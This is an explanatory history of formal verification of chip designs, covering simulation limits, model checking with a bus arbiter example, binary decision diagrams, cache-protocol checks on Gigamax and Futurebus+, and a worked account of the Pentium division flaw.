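# Formal Verification of Hardware Designs: The Industrial Record

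## How a chip is designed and checked before it is made

Formal verification of hardware uses mathematical proof to check a chip's design. Engineers write a requirement, for example that a multiplier always rounds its result correctly, in a language with an exact meaning. A program then tries to prove that the design meets the requirement for every permitted input. Chip makers such as Intel and IBM use this alongside simulation, in which they run the design on chosen inputs and check the results. Simulation can test a whole chip but only on a tiny share of the possible cases, while formal verification covers every case but only works for designs of moderate size. Both happen mainly before manufacture, when engineers can still fix an error by editing a text file.

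### From specification to silicon

A chip project begins with a product target that sets the chip's purpose, speed, power limit and cost limit. Architects turn the target into a specification and divide the chip into blocks, parts with their own interfaces that separate teams can build. Designers then write the chip's source code, called RTL (register-transfer level). RTL names the chip's registers, small stores of a few bits each, and defines what each will hold after the next tick of the clock. In an example from an IBM talk (2013), a register used as a counter goes to zero if the reset signal is on and otherwise goes up by one. *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) reports more than a million lines for a chip of 42 million transistors. *Formal Hardware Verification* (Seger, 2015) describes an Intel project of 3.5 million lines in which engineers changed 250,000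 lines in a single week.

A synthesis program converts the RTL into a list of logic gates (circuits that compute simple functions such as AND and OR) and the connections between them. Other programs place the gates on the chip's surface and route the wires, producing the layout, the shapes that the factory will print layer by layer. Any of these conversions can introduce an error, so engineers follow them with equivalence checking, an automatic proof that two versions of a design behave identically. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kondojjala, 2026) describes such checks after synthesis, after later changes to the gates and after every late correction.

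Tape-out is when the company sends the finished layout to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer, and the first chips come back two to four months later. Engineers mount them on test boards, boot an operating system and look for bugs that the earlier checks missed. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues (2009), in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, describe a typical Intel project as taking more than 500 engineers two to three years, with nine to twelve months of work on real chips after tape-out. The first version seldom goes on sale. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that their first version was good enough for production.

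### Why a late error costs more

An engineer testing one block can see every signal inside it, and a failed check usually points close to the fault. In the assembled chip, the same fault may appear much later as a wrong result in a different block, and someone has to trace it back. Once the project has frozen its RTL, a correction also needs a formal change order, new tests and another round of equivalence checking. After tape-out, it also needs new masks. A small repair may change only the wiring layers, but a larger one usually needs a whole new set, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process, according to Wong and colleagues. They add that a three-month delay can cost billions in the present market. Faults are also harder to find by then because engineers can no longer see or control most of the chip's internal state.

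IBM estimated that each hardware bug cost about a million dollars, and listed lost time and market share alongside that figure. The estimate is a round number with no breakdown. It looks low compared with the price of a mask set today, though one respin (a further manufacturing round to correct a chip) can fix many bugs. When a late stage of checking finds a major bug, IBM treats it as an escape, an error that an earlier stage should have caught, and the earlier team has to reproduce it in its own tests.

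Repairing a chip after it is sold is harder still, because a company can send its customers new software but cannot rewire their chips. New firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware, can sometimes work around the fault. In other cases the only remedy is to switch a feature off. Sarangi recounts how problems in the Pentium 4 led to the disabling of prefetching, the early loading of data that a program will probably need, in machines with several processors. The last resort is a recall, which cost Intel $475 million after the division error in its Pentium processor. Many errors are never fixed. *RemembERR*, a database of the errors that Intel and AMD published for their processors between 2008 and 2022, holds 1,128 distinct entries, and the makers suggested no workaround for 35.9% of Intel's and 28.1% of AMD's.

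### Simulation and its limits

Most errors found before tape-out are found by simulation. A simulator computes the value of every register in the RTL at each clock tick. A program called a testbench supplies the design's inputs and compares its outputs with those of a reference model, a simpler program that computes the correct results. Intel simulated the Pentium 4 both as a whole and as six large clusters, each in a testbench that imitated the neighbouring clusters. Of the 7,855 logic bugs on file at tape-out, Bentley credits simulation with finding 5,809, more than half of them at cluster level. Engineers found another 1,554 by reading the code, and the remaining 492 by formal verification, equivalence checking and some minor methods.

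Nobody can write enough tests by hand, so testbenches generate random inputs within set rules, such as a range of legal addresses. In coverage-driven testing, engineers also list the conditions they want the tests to reach, such as two simultaneous writes to one address, and count how many have been reached. By tape-out, the Pentium 4 team had reached nearly 90% of the almost 2.5 million conditions it was tracking inside single units, and 75% of the more than 250,000 that involved several units.

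Counting coverage showed Intel's engineers that their main test suite exercised less than 10% of the paths through the processor's microcode, the built-in programs that carry out complex instructions. The test writers had avoided slow events such as page faults, and the neglected paths contained several bugs. But a coverage figure counts only the situations that someone listed. As Kaivola and colleagues explain, engineers using this method hope that the same tests will also reach most of the interesting cases nobody thought of.

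Simulation speed is a harder problem. A full-chip simulation of Intel's Core i7 ran at 2 to 3 clock cycles a second, while the chip itself ran at 2.66 billion. At that speed, a single simulation would have needed roughly thirty to forty years to cover one second of the chip's operation. Intel spread the work over a large server farm, but all the simulation before tape-out still covered no more than a few minutes of the chip's running time. For the Pentium 4, Intel simulated 238 billion cycles, which is about four minutes at 1 GHz (Bentley's own estimate is two).

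Some faults appear only after far more clock cycles than simulation covers. AMD's Rome server processors can fail after 1,044 days of continuous running, as Fudzilla reported in *AMD's Rome falls after 1,044 days of uptime*. That is about 2.5 × 10^17 ticks of a 2.8 GHz counter, roughly a million times as many as Intel simulated for the whole Pentium 4. Simulation would find such a fault only if a tester thought to start the chip in a state close to the one it reaches after that long.

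It is also impossible to try every input of even a modest circuit. Foster (2020), in a University of Texas lecture, gives the example of a circuit that compares two 32-bit numbers. It has 2^64 possible input pairs, and testing one pair per microsecond would take 584,941 years. A single floating-point instruction with two 80-bit operands has 2^160 input combinations, and a Core i7 that tried one every clock cycle would need more than 10^31 years. Random sampling is good at finding errors that affect many inputs but bad at finding those that affect few. A multiplication bug in the Pentium 4 design, which formal verification caught, would have affected about one in 5 × 10^20 random pairs of operands. If each of the 238 billion simulated cycles had tried a new pair, the chance of hitting the bug would have been about one in two billion.

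Simulators have become faster, but designs have also grown. In *GSIM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) booted Linux on processors simulated with Verilator, a widely used open-source simulator. Verilator ran at about 900,000 cycles a second for a student's simple core and about 900 for XiangShan, a large open-source processor. At the slower speed, booting an operating system would take about nine days, since it may need 700 million cycles according to *CCSS* (2025). Chen, Zhao and colleagues' own simulator ran 7.34 times as fast as Verilator on XiangShan.

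Teams can run a design much faster by loading it into an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reprogram. *FoldSim* (Wang, Rout and colleagues, 2026) reports that one multiplication of two 1024×1024 matrices on a small graphics processor design took 4.24 seconds this way, against 26 hours in software simulation. Speeds like that let programmers run real software months before the first chips arrive. Debugging tools for FPGAs are limited, however, and the large commercial emulators, which are easier to debug on, are extremely expensive. None of these machines can work through 2^160 cases.

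### Model checking, with an arbiter as the example

Model checking is an automatic form of formal verification that covers all the states a design can reach. The engineer supplies the RTL, a set of properties and a set of assumptions. A property, also called an assertion, is a precise statement that the design should satisfy. An assumption is a statement about the design's inputs or surroundings that the model checker treats as true.

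A model checking run can end in a proof that the property always holds, or in a counterexample, a sequence of inputs and states leading to a violation, which the engineer can step through like a recorded simulation. It can also end without an answer, because the number of possible states doubles with each stored bit and the tool runs out of time or memory. Even then, the tool can often guarantee that no violation occurs within some fixed number of cycles after reset, which IBM's model checker reports as a "bounded pass". IBM's tool also warns of a vacuous pass, where a rule about what must follow a request holds only because no request ever occurs.

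An arbiter is small enough to check by hand. Suppose that two parts of a chip, requesters 0 and 1, share a bus, a set of wires that only one of them may use at a time. Each raises a signal when it wants the bus (`req0`, `req1`), and the arbiter replies with a grant (`gnt0`, `gnt1`). One stored bit, `last`, records who had the bus most recently, and when both ask, the other one gets it:

```
assign gnt0 = req0 && (!req1 || last == 1);
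assign gnt1 = req1 && (!req0 || last == 0);
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)     last <= 1;
  else if (gnt0) last <= 0;
  else if (gnt1) last <= 1;
```

The symbols `&&`, `||` and `!` stand for "and", "or" and "not". The arbiter has two requirements. It must never grant the bus to both requesters at once, and it must eventually grant every request. In SystemVerilog Assertions, the standard language for such statements, they read as follows, with a twin of the second line for requester 1:

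```
assert property (@(posedge clk) !(gnt0 && gnt1));
assert property (@(posedge clk) req0 |-> s_eventually gnt0);
```

The opening bracket means "at every clock tick", and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so must the right".

The rule against two grants is a safety property, which Foster (2020), in *Introduction to SystemVerilog Assertions (SVA)*, describes as "something bad never happens". The rule that every request succeeds is a liveness property, meaning that "something good eventually happens". A simulation can catch a violation of a safety property, because one bad moment is enough to break it. No finite run can break a liveness property, because the grant might still come on the next tick. A counterexample to liveness is therefore an endless run, which a model checker presents as a few opening steps followed by a loop that can repeat for ever.

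Checking safety here takes eight cases, because `last` has two possible values and the requests have four combinations. Both requests are active in only two of these cases, and in each of them `last` allows exactly one grant, so the property holds.

Liveness fails at first. Let requester 0 use the bus on the first tick and both ask on the second. The arbiter correctly serves requester 1, and requester 0 then withdraws its request and never asks again, so its earlier request goes unanswered. A University of Cambridge course note, *SOC TICK4 2010* (2010), warns of just this: an arbiter may forget a request that disappears before the grant. The usual remedy is to assume that a requester keeps asking until it succeeds:

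```
assume property (@(posedge clk) req0 && !gnt0 |=> req0);
```

Here `|=>` means "then, at the next tick". If requester 0 loses to requester 1, `last` becomes 1, and on the next tick requester 0 is still requesting and must win. With this assumption and the matching one for requester 1, and with reset off from then on, the liveness property holds, and neither requester waits more than one tick. An arbiter that always gave requester 0 priority would still pass the safety check, but the model checker would return a loop in which requester 0 requests the bus on every tick and requester 1 never gets it.

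Assumptions can also hide bugs. If a broken arbiter immediately grants every request, but engineers assume that its two requesters never make requests at the same time, the safety property passes, although the real chip may well violate it. Simulation offers some protection because, as *AutoSVA* (2021) explains, a simulator checks assumptions against the signals it sees. If both requesters make requests at the same time in a full-chip run, the false assumption fails visibly.

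Engineers use three main kinds of proof. Model checking automatically decides whether a design satisfies a property by covering all the design's reachable states. Equivalence checking proves that two versions of a design behave identically, such as the RTL and the gates that a synthesis program derived from it. In theorem proving, a person builds a proof in a formal logic while a program checks each step, so engineers can prove statements too large or too mathematical for automatic search. Intel's engineers, for example, used theorem proving to strengthen their specifications of floating-point arithmetic, which expressed the IEEE standard for correct results in mathematical form.

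## 1981–1993: Model checking reaches circuits, and the state explosion problem

### The first model checkers

Two pairs of researchers independently invented model checking in the early 1980s: Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France. Both built on temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Philosophers had developed it to study how natural language expresses time, and Amir Pnueli had brought it into computer science to reason about programs. Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic, such as G for "always from now on" and F for "at some point from now on". In this notation, the arbiter's ban on double grants is written G ¬(gnt0 ∧ gnt1).

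At first people wrote the proofs by hand, which was slow and error-prone. McMillan's doctoral thesis, *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), describes how Bochmann used temporal logic to verify an arbiter circuit but ignored its gate delays to keep the proof manageable. He therefore missed a bug, which Dill later demonstrated. Model checkers went on to find errors in several small circuits, including this arbiter.

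Clarke and Emerson had made the problem easier by restricting it to systems with a finite number of states, which include every digital circuit. A hand proof derives a formula from axioms, while a model checker builds a graph of one particular system, with a node for each state and an arrow for each permitted step, and works out which nodes satisfy the formula. According to *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994), the running time of the original algorithm was polynomial in the size of the graph and the length of the formula. An improved version, which Clarke and Emerson wrote with Sistla, needed time proportional to the product of the two.

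The early tools built the graph either from the circuit's gates, under some model of their timing, or from a description in a Pascal-like language. They could handle between 10,000 and 100,000 states at about 100 states a second, so the largest graphs took around a quarter of an hour. That was enough to find previously unknown errors in several published circuit designs.

### The search as a fixed point

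To prove a safety property, a model checker needs the set of reachable states. It starts from the reset states, adds every state that can follow in one clock tick, and repeats until a round adds nothing new:

```
S(0)   = reset states
S(k+1) = S(k) together with all successors of S(k)
stop when S(k+1) = S(k)
```

A three-bit counter that starts at 0, goes up by one on each tick and returns to 0 after 5 illustrates the search. The set of reached states begins as {0}, becomes {0, 1} after one round, and is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} after five. The sixth round adds nothing, because the only successor of 5 is 0, so the set is a fixed point. Three bits can also represent 6 and 7, but the counter never reaches them, so the property "the counter never exceeds 5" holds for unlimited time. If the designer had forgotten the return to 0, the sixth round would have added 6, and the tool would have traced back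 to the reset state and printed the shortest counterexample.

The search must end, because the set only grows and the number of states is finite. But it needs as many rounds as there are clock ticks between reset and the most distant state, which can be a very large number even for a simple circuit. A 32-bit counter goes through its 4.3 billion states one at a time, so the search needs about 4.3 billion rounds. The fault that stops AMD's Rome processors after 1,044 days would lie about 10^17 rounds from reset.

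Checking liveness also uses a fixed point, but the set shrinks instead of growing. To check whether requester 0 of the arbiter can wait forever, the tool collects all situations in which requester 0 is requesting and gets no grant. It then deletes every situation that has no successor inside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. Any situation that remains has an endless path through waiting situations, which the tool uses to build a looping counterexample. For the fair arbiter, the set holds one situation, in which both are requesting and `last` is 0. Its successors lie outside the set, so the tool deletes it and the property holds. For the arbiter that always prefers requester 0, the same search for requester 1 never empties the set, because the situation in which both are requesting can follow itself.

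### The arithmetic of state explosion

A design with n stored bits has up to 2^n states, so the early tools' limit of 100,000 states allowed fewer than 17 bits that could vary freely. At 100 states a second, checking a design with 27 such bits would take about two weeks, and one with 40 bits about 350 years. A machine twice as fast could handle only one more bit in the same time.

A circuit with 300 bits of storage, slightly less than ten 32-bit registers hold, has about 2 × 10^90 possible states. The observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms, so no machine could store a list of all those states.

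Many designs can reach only a fraction of their states, like the counter, which reaches six of eight. But when independent parts run side by side, their numbers of reachable states multiply. Ten independent controllers with ten reachable states each have 10^10 reachable combinations, and an eleventh raises that to 10^11. Clarke and colleagues recall that this growth led many specialists to predict that model checking would never be practical for large circuits.

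### What the complexity results imply

Model checking takes time proportional to the size of the graph, but the graph can double with each stored bit. The RTL that engineers supply grows in length roughly in step with the number of registers, so the linear bound can be misleading.

Complexity theorists measure a problem by how the work grows with the length of the input. When the input is the circuit itself, deciding whether it can ever reach a bad state is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the input, with no limit on time. A PSPACE-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. PSPACE includes NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly.

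A program can search 2^300 states with little memory. To check whether the circuit can get from state A to state B within a certain number of steps, it tries every possible halfway state in turn and checks each half the same way. For 300 bits, it would keep roughly 300 halfway states in memory at a time, or about 11 kilobytes. It would take far longer than listing the states.

The result implies that nobody should expect a method that is fast on every circuit, because such a method would also solve every problem in NP quickly. Most researchers believe this is impossible, although no one has proved it. The result does not imply that any particular circuit is hard. The worst cases are circuits that theorists build to encode difficult puzzles, and an engineer's bus controller may have a much simpler structure. Equivalence checking shows that a worst-case result can matter little in practice.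 Baumgartner (2011), in the IBM talk *Hardware Verification Foundations*, points out that comparing two circuits whose registers correspond one to one is NP-complete, yet the technique is mature and chip makers use it everywhere. Without that correspondence, the complexity rises to PSPACE.

Clarke and Sistla proved another PSPACE result about the length of the formula. For linear temporal logic, in which a formula describes single runs of the system, the known algorithms take time exponential in the formula's length. Lichtenstein and Pnueli argued that this may be acceptable because formulas are usually short and the time is only linear in the size of the graph. The number of states remained the main obstacle.

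### Binary decision diagrams

A data structure for logic functions made it possible to avoid listing states. *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation* (Bryant, 1986) refined an older idea, the binary decision diagram (BDD), which represents a function of several bits as a sequence of tests. For example, the function a1b1 + a2b2 is 1 if a1 and b1 are both 1 or if a2 and b2 are both 1. A full decision tree for this function tests the four bits one after another. It has 15 decision nodes and 16 answers at the bottom, so it is no smaller than a table of all cases.

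Bryant fixed one order in which every path tests the variables, and then shrank the tree with three rules:

- Keep only one answer node for 0 and one for 1.
- Merge two nodes that test the same variable and lead to the same places.
- Remove a node if both of its branches lead to the same place.

With the order a1, b1, a2, b2, the tree collapses to four decision nodes and two answers:

```
a1:  if 0 go to a2        if 1 go to b1
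b1:  if 0 go to a2        if 1 answer 1
a2:  if 0 answer 0        if 1 go to b2
b2:  if 0 answer 0        if 1 answer 1
```

Bryant proved that, for a given variable order, every Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram. Two circuits therefore compute the same function if and only if their diagrams match, and a formula is unsatisfiable only if its diagram is the single node 0.

An algorithm called Apply combines two diagrams, for example with AND, by walking down both at once. It sets the next variable to 0 and combines what remains of the two functions, then does the same for 1. It stores each result so that it never handles the same pair of nodes twice, and the number of pairs is at most the product of the two diagrams' sizes. A program can use Apply gate by gate to build the diagram of each output of a circuit.

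The order of the variables can decide whether any of this is feasible. The longer function a1b1 + a2b2 + ... + anbn is an example. If each a is next to its b, the diagram only has to record whether an earlier pair was already 1 and what the last a was. It has 2n + 2 nodes, including the two answers. If all the a's come first, the diagram has to record all their values before it reaches the first b. Each of the 2^n combinations of a's leaves a different function of the b's and needs its own part of the diagram, so the total is 2^(n+1) nodes.

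| Pairs (n) | Nodes with a1, b1, a2, b2, ... | Nodes with all a's first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 22 | 2,048 |
| 32 | 66 | 8,589,934,592 |

Finding the best order is a very hard problem (coNP-complete), but Bryant found that someone who understood the circuit could usually choose a good one. For an arithmetic unit that adds and compares two words, the natural choice is to interleave their bits. Bryant tried this order first and found none better. He verified a 64-bit unit of 927 gates in 96 minutes on a machine that ran about a million instructions a second. The unit has 2.2 × 10^40 possible input combinations, and the largest diagram had 2,897 nodes.

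Multipliers need large diagrams under every variable order. Bryant proved that, whatever the order, at least one output bit of an n-bit multiplier needs a diagram of at least 2^(n/8) nodes. That bound is only 256 nodes for 64-bit numbers, but he suspected that the diagrams were much larger, and his measurements supported this. His 8-bit multipliers needed at most 5,000 nodes per output, but beyond 10 bits some outputs needed more than 100,000. In 1991 he showed that the middle bit of the product alone needs an exponentially large diagram under every order. The lecture notes *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* give 40,563,945 nodes for all outputs of a 16-bit multiplier, growing by a factor of 2.86 with each further bit. If that rate held, a 32-bit multiplier would need about 8 × 10^14 nodes, far above the practical limit of around 100,000 that the notes give.

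### Sets of states as formulas

In 1987 Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, saw that decision diagrams could replace the model checker's list of states. Coudert, Berthet and Madre, and separately Pixley, used diagrams in a similar way to compare two state machines.

A state is a row of bits, so a formula over those bits represents the set of states that make it true. Call the bits of the three-bit counter c2, c1 and c0, from highest to lowest. Its six reachable states are those that satisfy ¬(c2 ∧ c1), because only 6 and 7 have both upper bits set. The size of a formula has little to do with the size of its set. With 300 bits, the formula "the lowest bit is 0" represents 2^299 states and needs only one decision node.

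The behaviour of the circuit also becomes a formula, T, over two copies of the bits, one for the present state and one for the next. In the counter the lowest bit flips on every tick, so part of T is c0' = ¬c0, where the dash marks the next value. One round of the search then takes four operations on diagrams. The program

1. combines S, the formula for the states found so far, with T, using AND, which gives all steps that start in S;
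2. removes the present-state bits, replacing the formula for each such bit by "true with the bit at 0, or true with the bit at 1";
3. renames the next-state bits as present-state bits, which leaves the formula for all successors;
4. joins this to S with OR and compares the result with the old S.

The last comparison is trivial because equal sets have the same diagram. In this method, called symbolic model checking, the tool computes the successors of all states in the set together, without examining them individually.

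Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in a journal paper also titled *Symbolic Model Checking*, reported checking models with more than 10^20 states, when published methods that listed states had reached at most about 10^8. Their example was a simple processor pipeline with four registers. It read two operands, performed an operation and wrote back the result, and a shortcut let the next instruction use that result at once. The property required that an instruction such as "put the exclusive-or of registers a and b into c" have this effect three ticks later, and that no other register change. With 12-bit registers, the pipeline had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. An 8-bit version required 42,000 nodes and 22 minutes on a Sun workstation.

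Only 67 freely varying bits are needed to exceed 10^20 states, so the growth in cost is more informative than the number itself. The diagram for T grew in proportion to the width of the registers because Burch and colleagues grouped the variables by bit position, and only a fixed amount of information, such as the carry of an addition, passed from one position to the next. The running time was therefore polynomial in the width, while the number of states was exponential. Burch and colleagues warned that a multiplication or a barrel shift, which moves a word by a variable number of places, would quickly make the diagrams unmanageable. They also said that diagrams do not improve the worst case.

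McMillan built the method into a tool called SMV, which takes a description of a system and a list of its properties written in temporal logic. SMV's input language lets a variable take any of several values at a step, with no rule for choosing between them. Few hardware languages of the time offered this. Engineers can use it to leave out a component's internal workings and still cover everything the component might do. SMV became widely available, and engineers could use it without learning how decision diagrams work.

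### Two cache protocols: Gigamax and Futurebus+

Model checking came to industry's notice through checks on computers with several processors. Each processor keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one processor changes a value, the copies in other caches become wrong, so the hardware follows a cache-coherence protocol, a set of rules for passing messages and discarding old copies. These protocols suit model checking well because they involve little arithmetic and a great many possible orders of events. McMillan's *Parameterized Verification of the FLASH Cache Coherence Protocol by Compositional Model Checking* calls their verification perhaps the earliest commercial application of model checking.

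Engineers at Encore Computer Corporation, among them Jim Schwalbe, let McMillan use the protocol of their Gigamax multiprocessor. His model covered the processors and the interfaces through which they reached local and remote parts of the machine. He checked whether the protocol could deadlock, reaching a state in which everything waits for something else, and whether the processors saw memory operations in a consistent order. SMV found a deadlock, which he corrected. The errors in the protocol arose from complicated sequences of events that random simulation would have been very unlikely to produce.

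A check of this kind covers a fixed number of processors, and a customer might buy a machine with more. McMillan therefore built by hand an abstract process to stand for any number of processors on a bus. If the abstract process combined with one more processor can do only what the abstract process can do alone, then by induction it represents a bus of any length. SMV could check that condition automatically. The model was still small by later standards. *TLA Verification of Cache Coherence Protocols* (1999), a report from the computer maker Compaq, puts the specification that McMillan and Schwalbe verified at 500 lines, and describes a protocol for Compaq's Alpha computers as too complex to verify completely.

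Futurebus+ was an IEEE standard for the bus connecting processors and memories, meant for many manufacturers. Its designers had worked on the coherence protocol for more than four years and had checked it only informally. In the summer of 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon wrote a model of it in about 2,300 lines of SMV. The largest configuration had eight processors on three linked buses and more than 10^30 states.

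Clarke and colleagues list what the model left out:

- One step of the model stood for a complete transaction on a bus, with no signalling in between.
- The choice of which processor used the bus next was arbitrary, although the standard laid down two methods.
- There was only one cache line, the unit of data that caches copy, and its contents were a single bit.
- Parity errors and other exceptional events did not occur.
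- Two commands for direct transfers to and from memory were missing.

Some of these simplifications are safe. Allowing any order of access includes every order the standard permits, and the group argued that transactions on different lines cannot affect one another. Others limit what the result covers, since the check could not detect parity errors.

The properties defined coherence independently of how the protocol achieves it. If one cache may write to a line, no other cache may hold a copy. Any two caches with copies must hold the same data, which must match memory unless memory's copy is out of date. It must always remain possible for each cache to gain access to the line.

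One of the errors could occur with only two processors on one bus. Processor 1 holds the only copy of a line and has not changed it. Processor 2 asks for a copy that it can write to. The standard lets processor 1 postpone discarding its own copy. Meanwhile, memory sends the data to processor 2, which records its copy as shared. But processor 1 still has the line marked as exclusively its own, so it may write to it without notifying processor 2. If it does, the two caches hold different data. The group's fix was to require processor 1 to mark its copy as shared when it postpones the discard.

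The other error Clarke and colleagues describe was a deadlock between two buses joined by a bridge. Processors 1 and 3 are on one bus and processor 2 is on the other, and all three hold shared copies. Processors 1 and 2 each try to invalidate the others' copies at about the same time. Processor 3 and the bridge both postpone their responses to processor 1. The bridge detects the collision and, as the standard requires, tries to resolve it by invalidating processor 1's copy. Processor 3 signals that the line is busy, so the bridge starts waiting for a completed response on that bus. Processor 3 then finishes and responds, but the bridge has to postpone this response too, because processor 2's copy is still valid. The bridge is now waiting for a completed response that can never come. Clearing the bridge's waiting mark once processor 3 has finished removes the deadlock.

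Both errors depend on operations that overlap while a reply is outstanding. To notice them, a reader of the standard would have had to imagine the particular interleaving, and the English description did not cover all scenarios. According to Clarke (1994), in *Automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems*, this was apparently the first time that formal methods had found nontrivial errors in an IEEE standard. *A Platform for Combining Deductive with Algorithmic Verification*, which describes a tool built on top of SMV, reports a further bug in Futurebus+ that the check had missed. Listing states one by one also remained useful for protocols. In *Automatic Verification of the SCI Cache Coherence Protocol*, Stern and Dill used Murφ, which works this way, to find several errors in another IEEE standard.

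### The limits in 1993

By 1993 refinements of the method had raised the number of states in the largest examples to 10^100. Clarke reports a pipelined arithmetic unit with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10^1300 states. For that example the researchers used abstraction, replacing the data values with a few representative ones.

Such counts are a poor guide to what a tool could handle, because difficulty depended more on a design's structure. A 16-bit multiplier needs no registers and has only 32 input bits, yet its diagrams were hundreds of times too large. Cache protocols had a similar problem. Clarke and colleagues say that the diagrams grew exponentially with the number of cache lines, and that the Futurebus+ model had only one line for this reason. In early experiments with symmetry, they treated interchangeable lines as one case, which reduced some diagrams by a factor of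 ten or more. They judged that many realistic systems were still too large, and hoped to divide such systems into parts and verify each separately.

A complete processor was far beyond the reach of model checking. The largest examples checked without abstraction had 10^100 states, which corresponds to about 332 stored bits. Intel's Pentium, which went on sale in 1993, had 131,072 bits in its two 8-kilobyte caches alone.

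## 1994–2003: The Pentium division flaw and the first company programmes

### How the Pentium divided

Intel's Pentium computed two bits of a quotient per clock cycle, up from one in its predecessor, the 486, because it divided in base four. Its division method, SRT, is named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who invented it independently in the late 1950s.

SRT follows the steps of long division on paper. At each step the circuit picks a quotient digit q, subtracts q times the divisor d from the partial remainder p, and multiplies what is left by four, ready for the next digit:

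```
next p = 4 × (p − q × d)
```

In long division on paper, a wrong digit means redoing the step. SRT avoids this by allowing the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so that a later negative digit can correct an earlier one that was slightly too large, much as 29 is 3 tens minus 1. The circuit therefore needs only approximate values of p and d to choose a digit, which it can look up in a table.

The method works as long as p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. If p is between 4d/3 and 5d/3, the digit can be 1 or 2, but between 5d/3 and 8d/3 it must be 2. If the table gives 0 in this higher range, the next remainder is too large for later digits to correct.

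The hardware first scales both numbers to between 1 and 2. The Pentium's table had a row for every eighth from −8 to 8, which takes seven bits of p, and a column for every sixteenth from 1 to 2, which takes four bits of d. Many of its 2,048 cells lie outside the range p can reach, and Intel filled those with 0.

To save time, the circuit stored p as two numbers, a sum and a set of postponed carries, and added only their leading bits for the lookup. Ignoring the lower bits can lose a carry, so the lookup sometimes lands one cell, or an eighth, too low. Designers must therefore lower some of the boundaries between digits by an eighth, but not the upper edge of the region for 2, because the lookup can still land in the higher cell.

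### The missing entries

In 1994 Intel said that a faulty script had left five entries out of the table, and *Microprocessor Report*'s analysis that December, *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, gave the same number. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) reconstructed the table from the pattern of transistors visible under a microscope and found 16 entries missing. Five of them caused wrong results and the other 11 had no effect. The upper edge of the region of the table containing the value 2 followed a line an eighth too low, which suggests a mistake in the formula rather than in copying. Intel's explanation may still be true in a narrow sense, if the "script" was the program that calculated the table.

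Robert Colwell, who led the design of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, gave a different account, in which managers pressed the engineers to shrink the table, the engineers produced a proof that the smaller table would work, and the testers trusted the proof, which was wrong. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects this account because Colwell said the Pentium inherited its table from the 486, which had none, and because the Pentium's table circuit had eight unused rows that Intel could simply have removed.

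The best-known wrong division is 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. Scaling turns these into 1.000365 and 1.4999995, and the circuit doubles the quotient at the end to compensate. The division then runs as follows:

| Step | Partial remainder p | Correct digit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1 |
| 5 | −1.9065 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | 0 |
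| 8 | −2.0143 | −2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 2 |

(At steps 7 and 8 the rules also allow −1 and 2, which lead to the same remainder.) At step 9, p is 2.63 times d, just under the limit of 8/3, so the digit has to be 2. The lookup rounds p down to 3.875 and d down to 1.4375, and the cell for that pair is one of the five. The Pentium reads 0 and subtracts nothing, so the next remainder would be 4 × 3.9427 = 15.7709. The circuit can only represent numbers from −8 to 8, so it drops 16 and continues from −0.2291.

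The lost 16 makes the quotient too small by (16 ÷ d) × 2 ÷ 4^9, or about 0.0000814. The Pentium returns 1.33373907 instead of the correct 1.33382045. Multiplying the wrong answer by the divisor gives 4,195,579, which is 256 less than the dividend.

### Why testing missed it, and what it cost

About one random division in 9 billion reaches a missing cell, because the remainder must enter the top eighth of its range while the postponed carries fall in a particular way several times in a row. A full-precision division took 39 clock cycles. At that rate, all the cycles Intel later simulated for the Pentium 4 would have covered about 6 billion random divisions, and would more likely than not have missed the flaw.

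A finished 66 MHz Pentium could do 9 billion divisions in about an hour and a half, although someone would have had to check the answers against a trusted source. Intel's own testing found the flaw in May 1994, a year after the chip went on sale. Checking only the division lookup table would have been quicker, since it had just 2,048 cells. That check would have needed an independently derived formula, because the faulty table would have passed a check based on Intel's mistaken boundary.

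Intel corrected the design without announcing the flaw. In October 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician summing reciprocals of primes, noticed that three Pentiums gave a wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, and his emails reached an online forum and then the press. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. It estimated that a typical user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold a competing processor, estimated once every few days. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement, at a cost of $475 million. Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the flaw in actual use, which favours Intel's estimate over IBM's.

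Intel simplified the table in the corrected chip by putting 2 in all the unused cells above the region for 2. This removed the ragged upper edge and cut the circuit from 112 rows of logic to 74.

Intel had been working on model checking since 1990, before the Pentium flaw, but the flaw showed engineers across the industry how much a missed bug could cost. *Computer-aided verification* (1996), an introduction to theorem proving and model checking for engineers, opens with the flaw and its cost, which some put at $500 million.

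### Simulation with unknown values

The model checkers of the time handled arithmetic circuits poorly, because these circuits have wide inputs and decision diagrams for multiplication grow exponentially. Intel relied on symbolic trajectory evaluation (STE), which Carl-Johan Seger developed with Randal Bryant, the inventor of the reduced decision diagram. STE is a form of symbolic simulation, in which variables replace fixed input values so that one run covers many cases. A signal in STE can carry 0, 1, a formula over variables, or X for "unknown".

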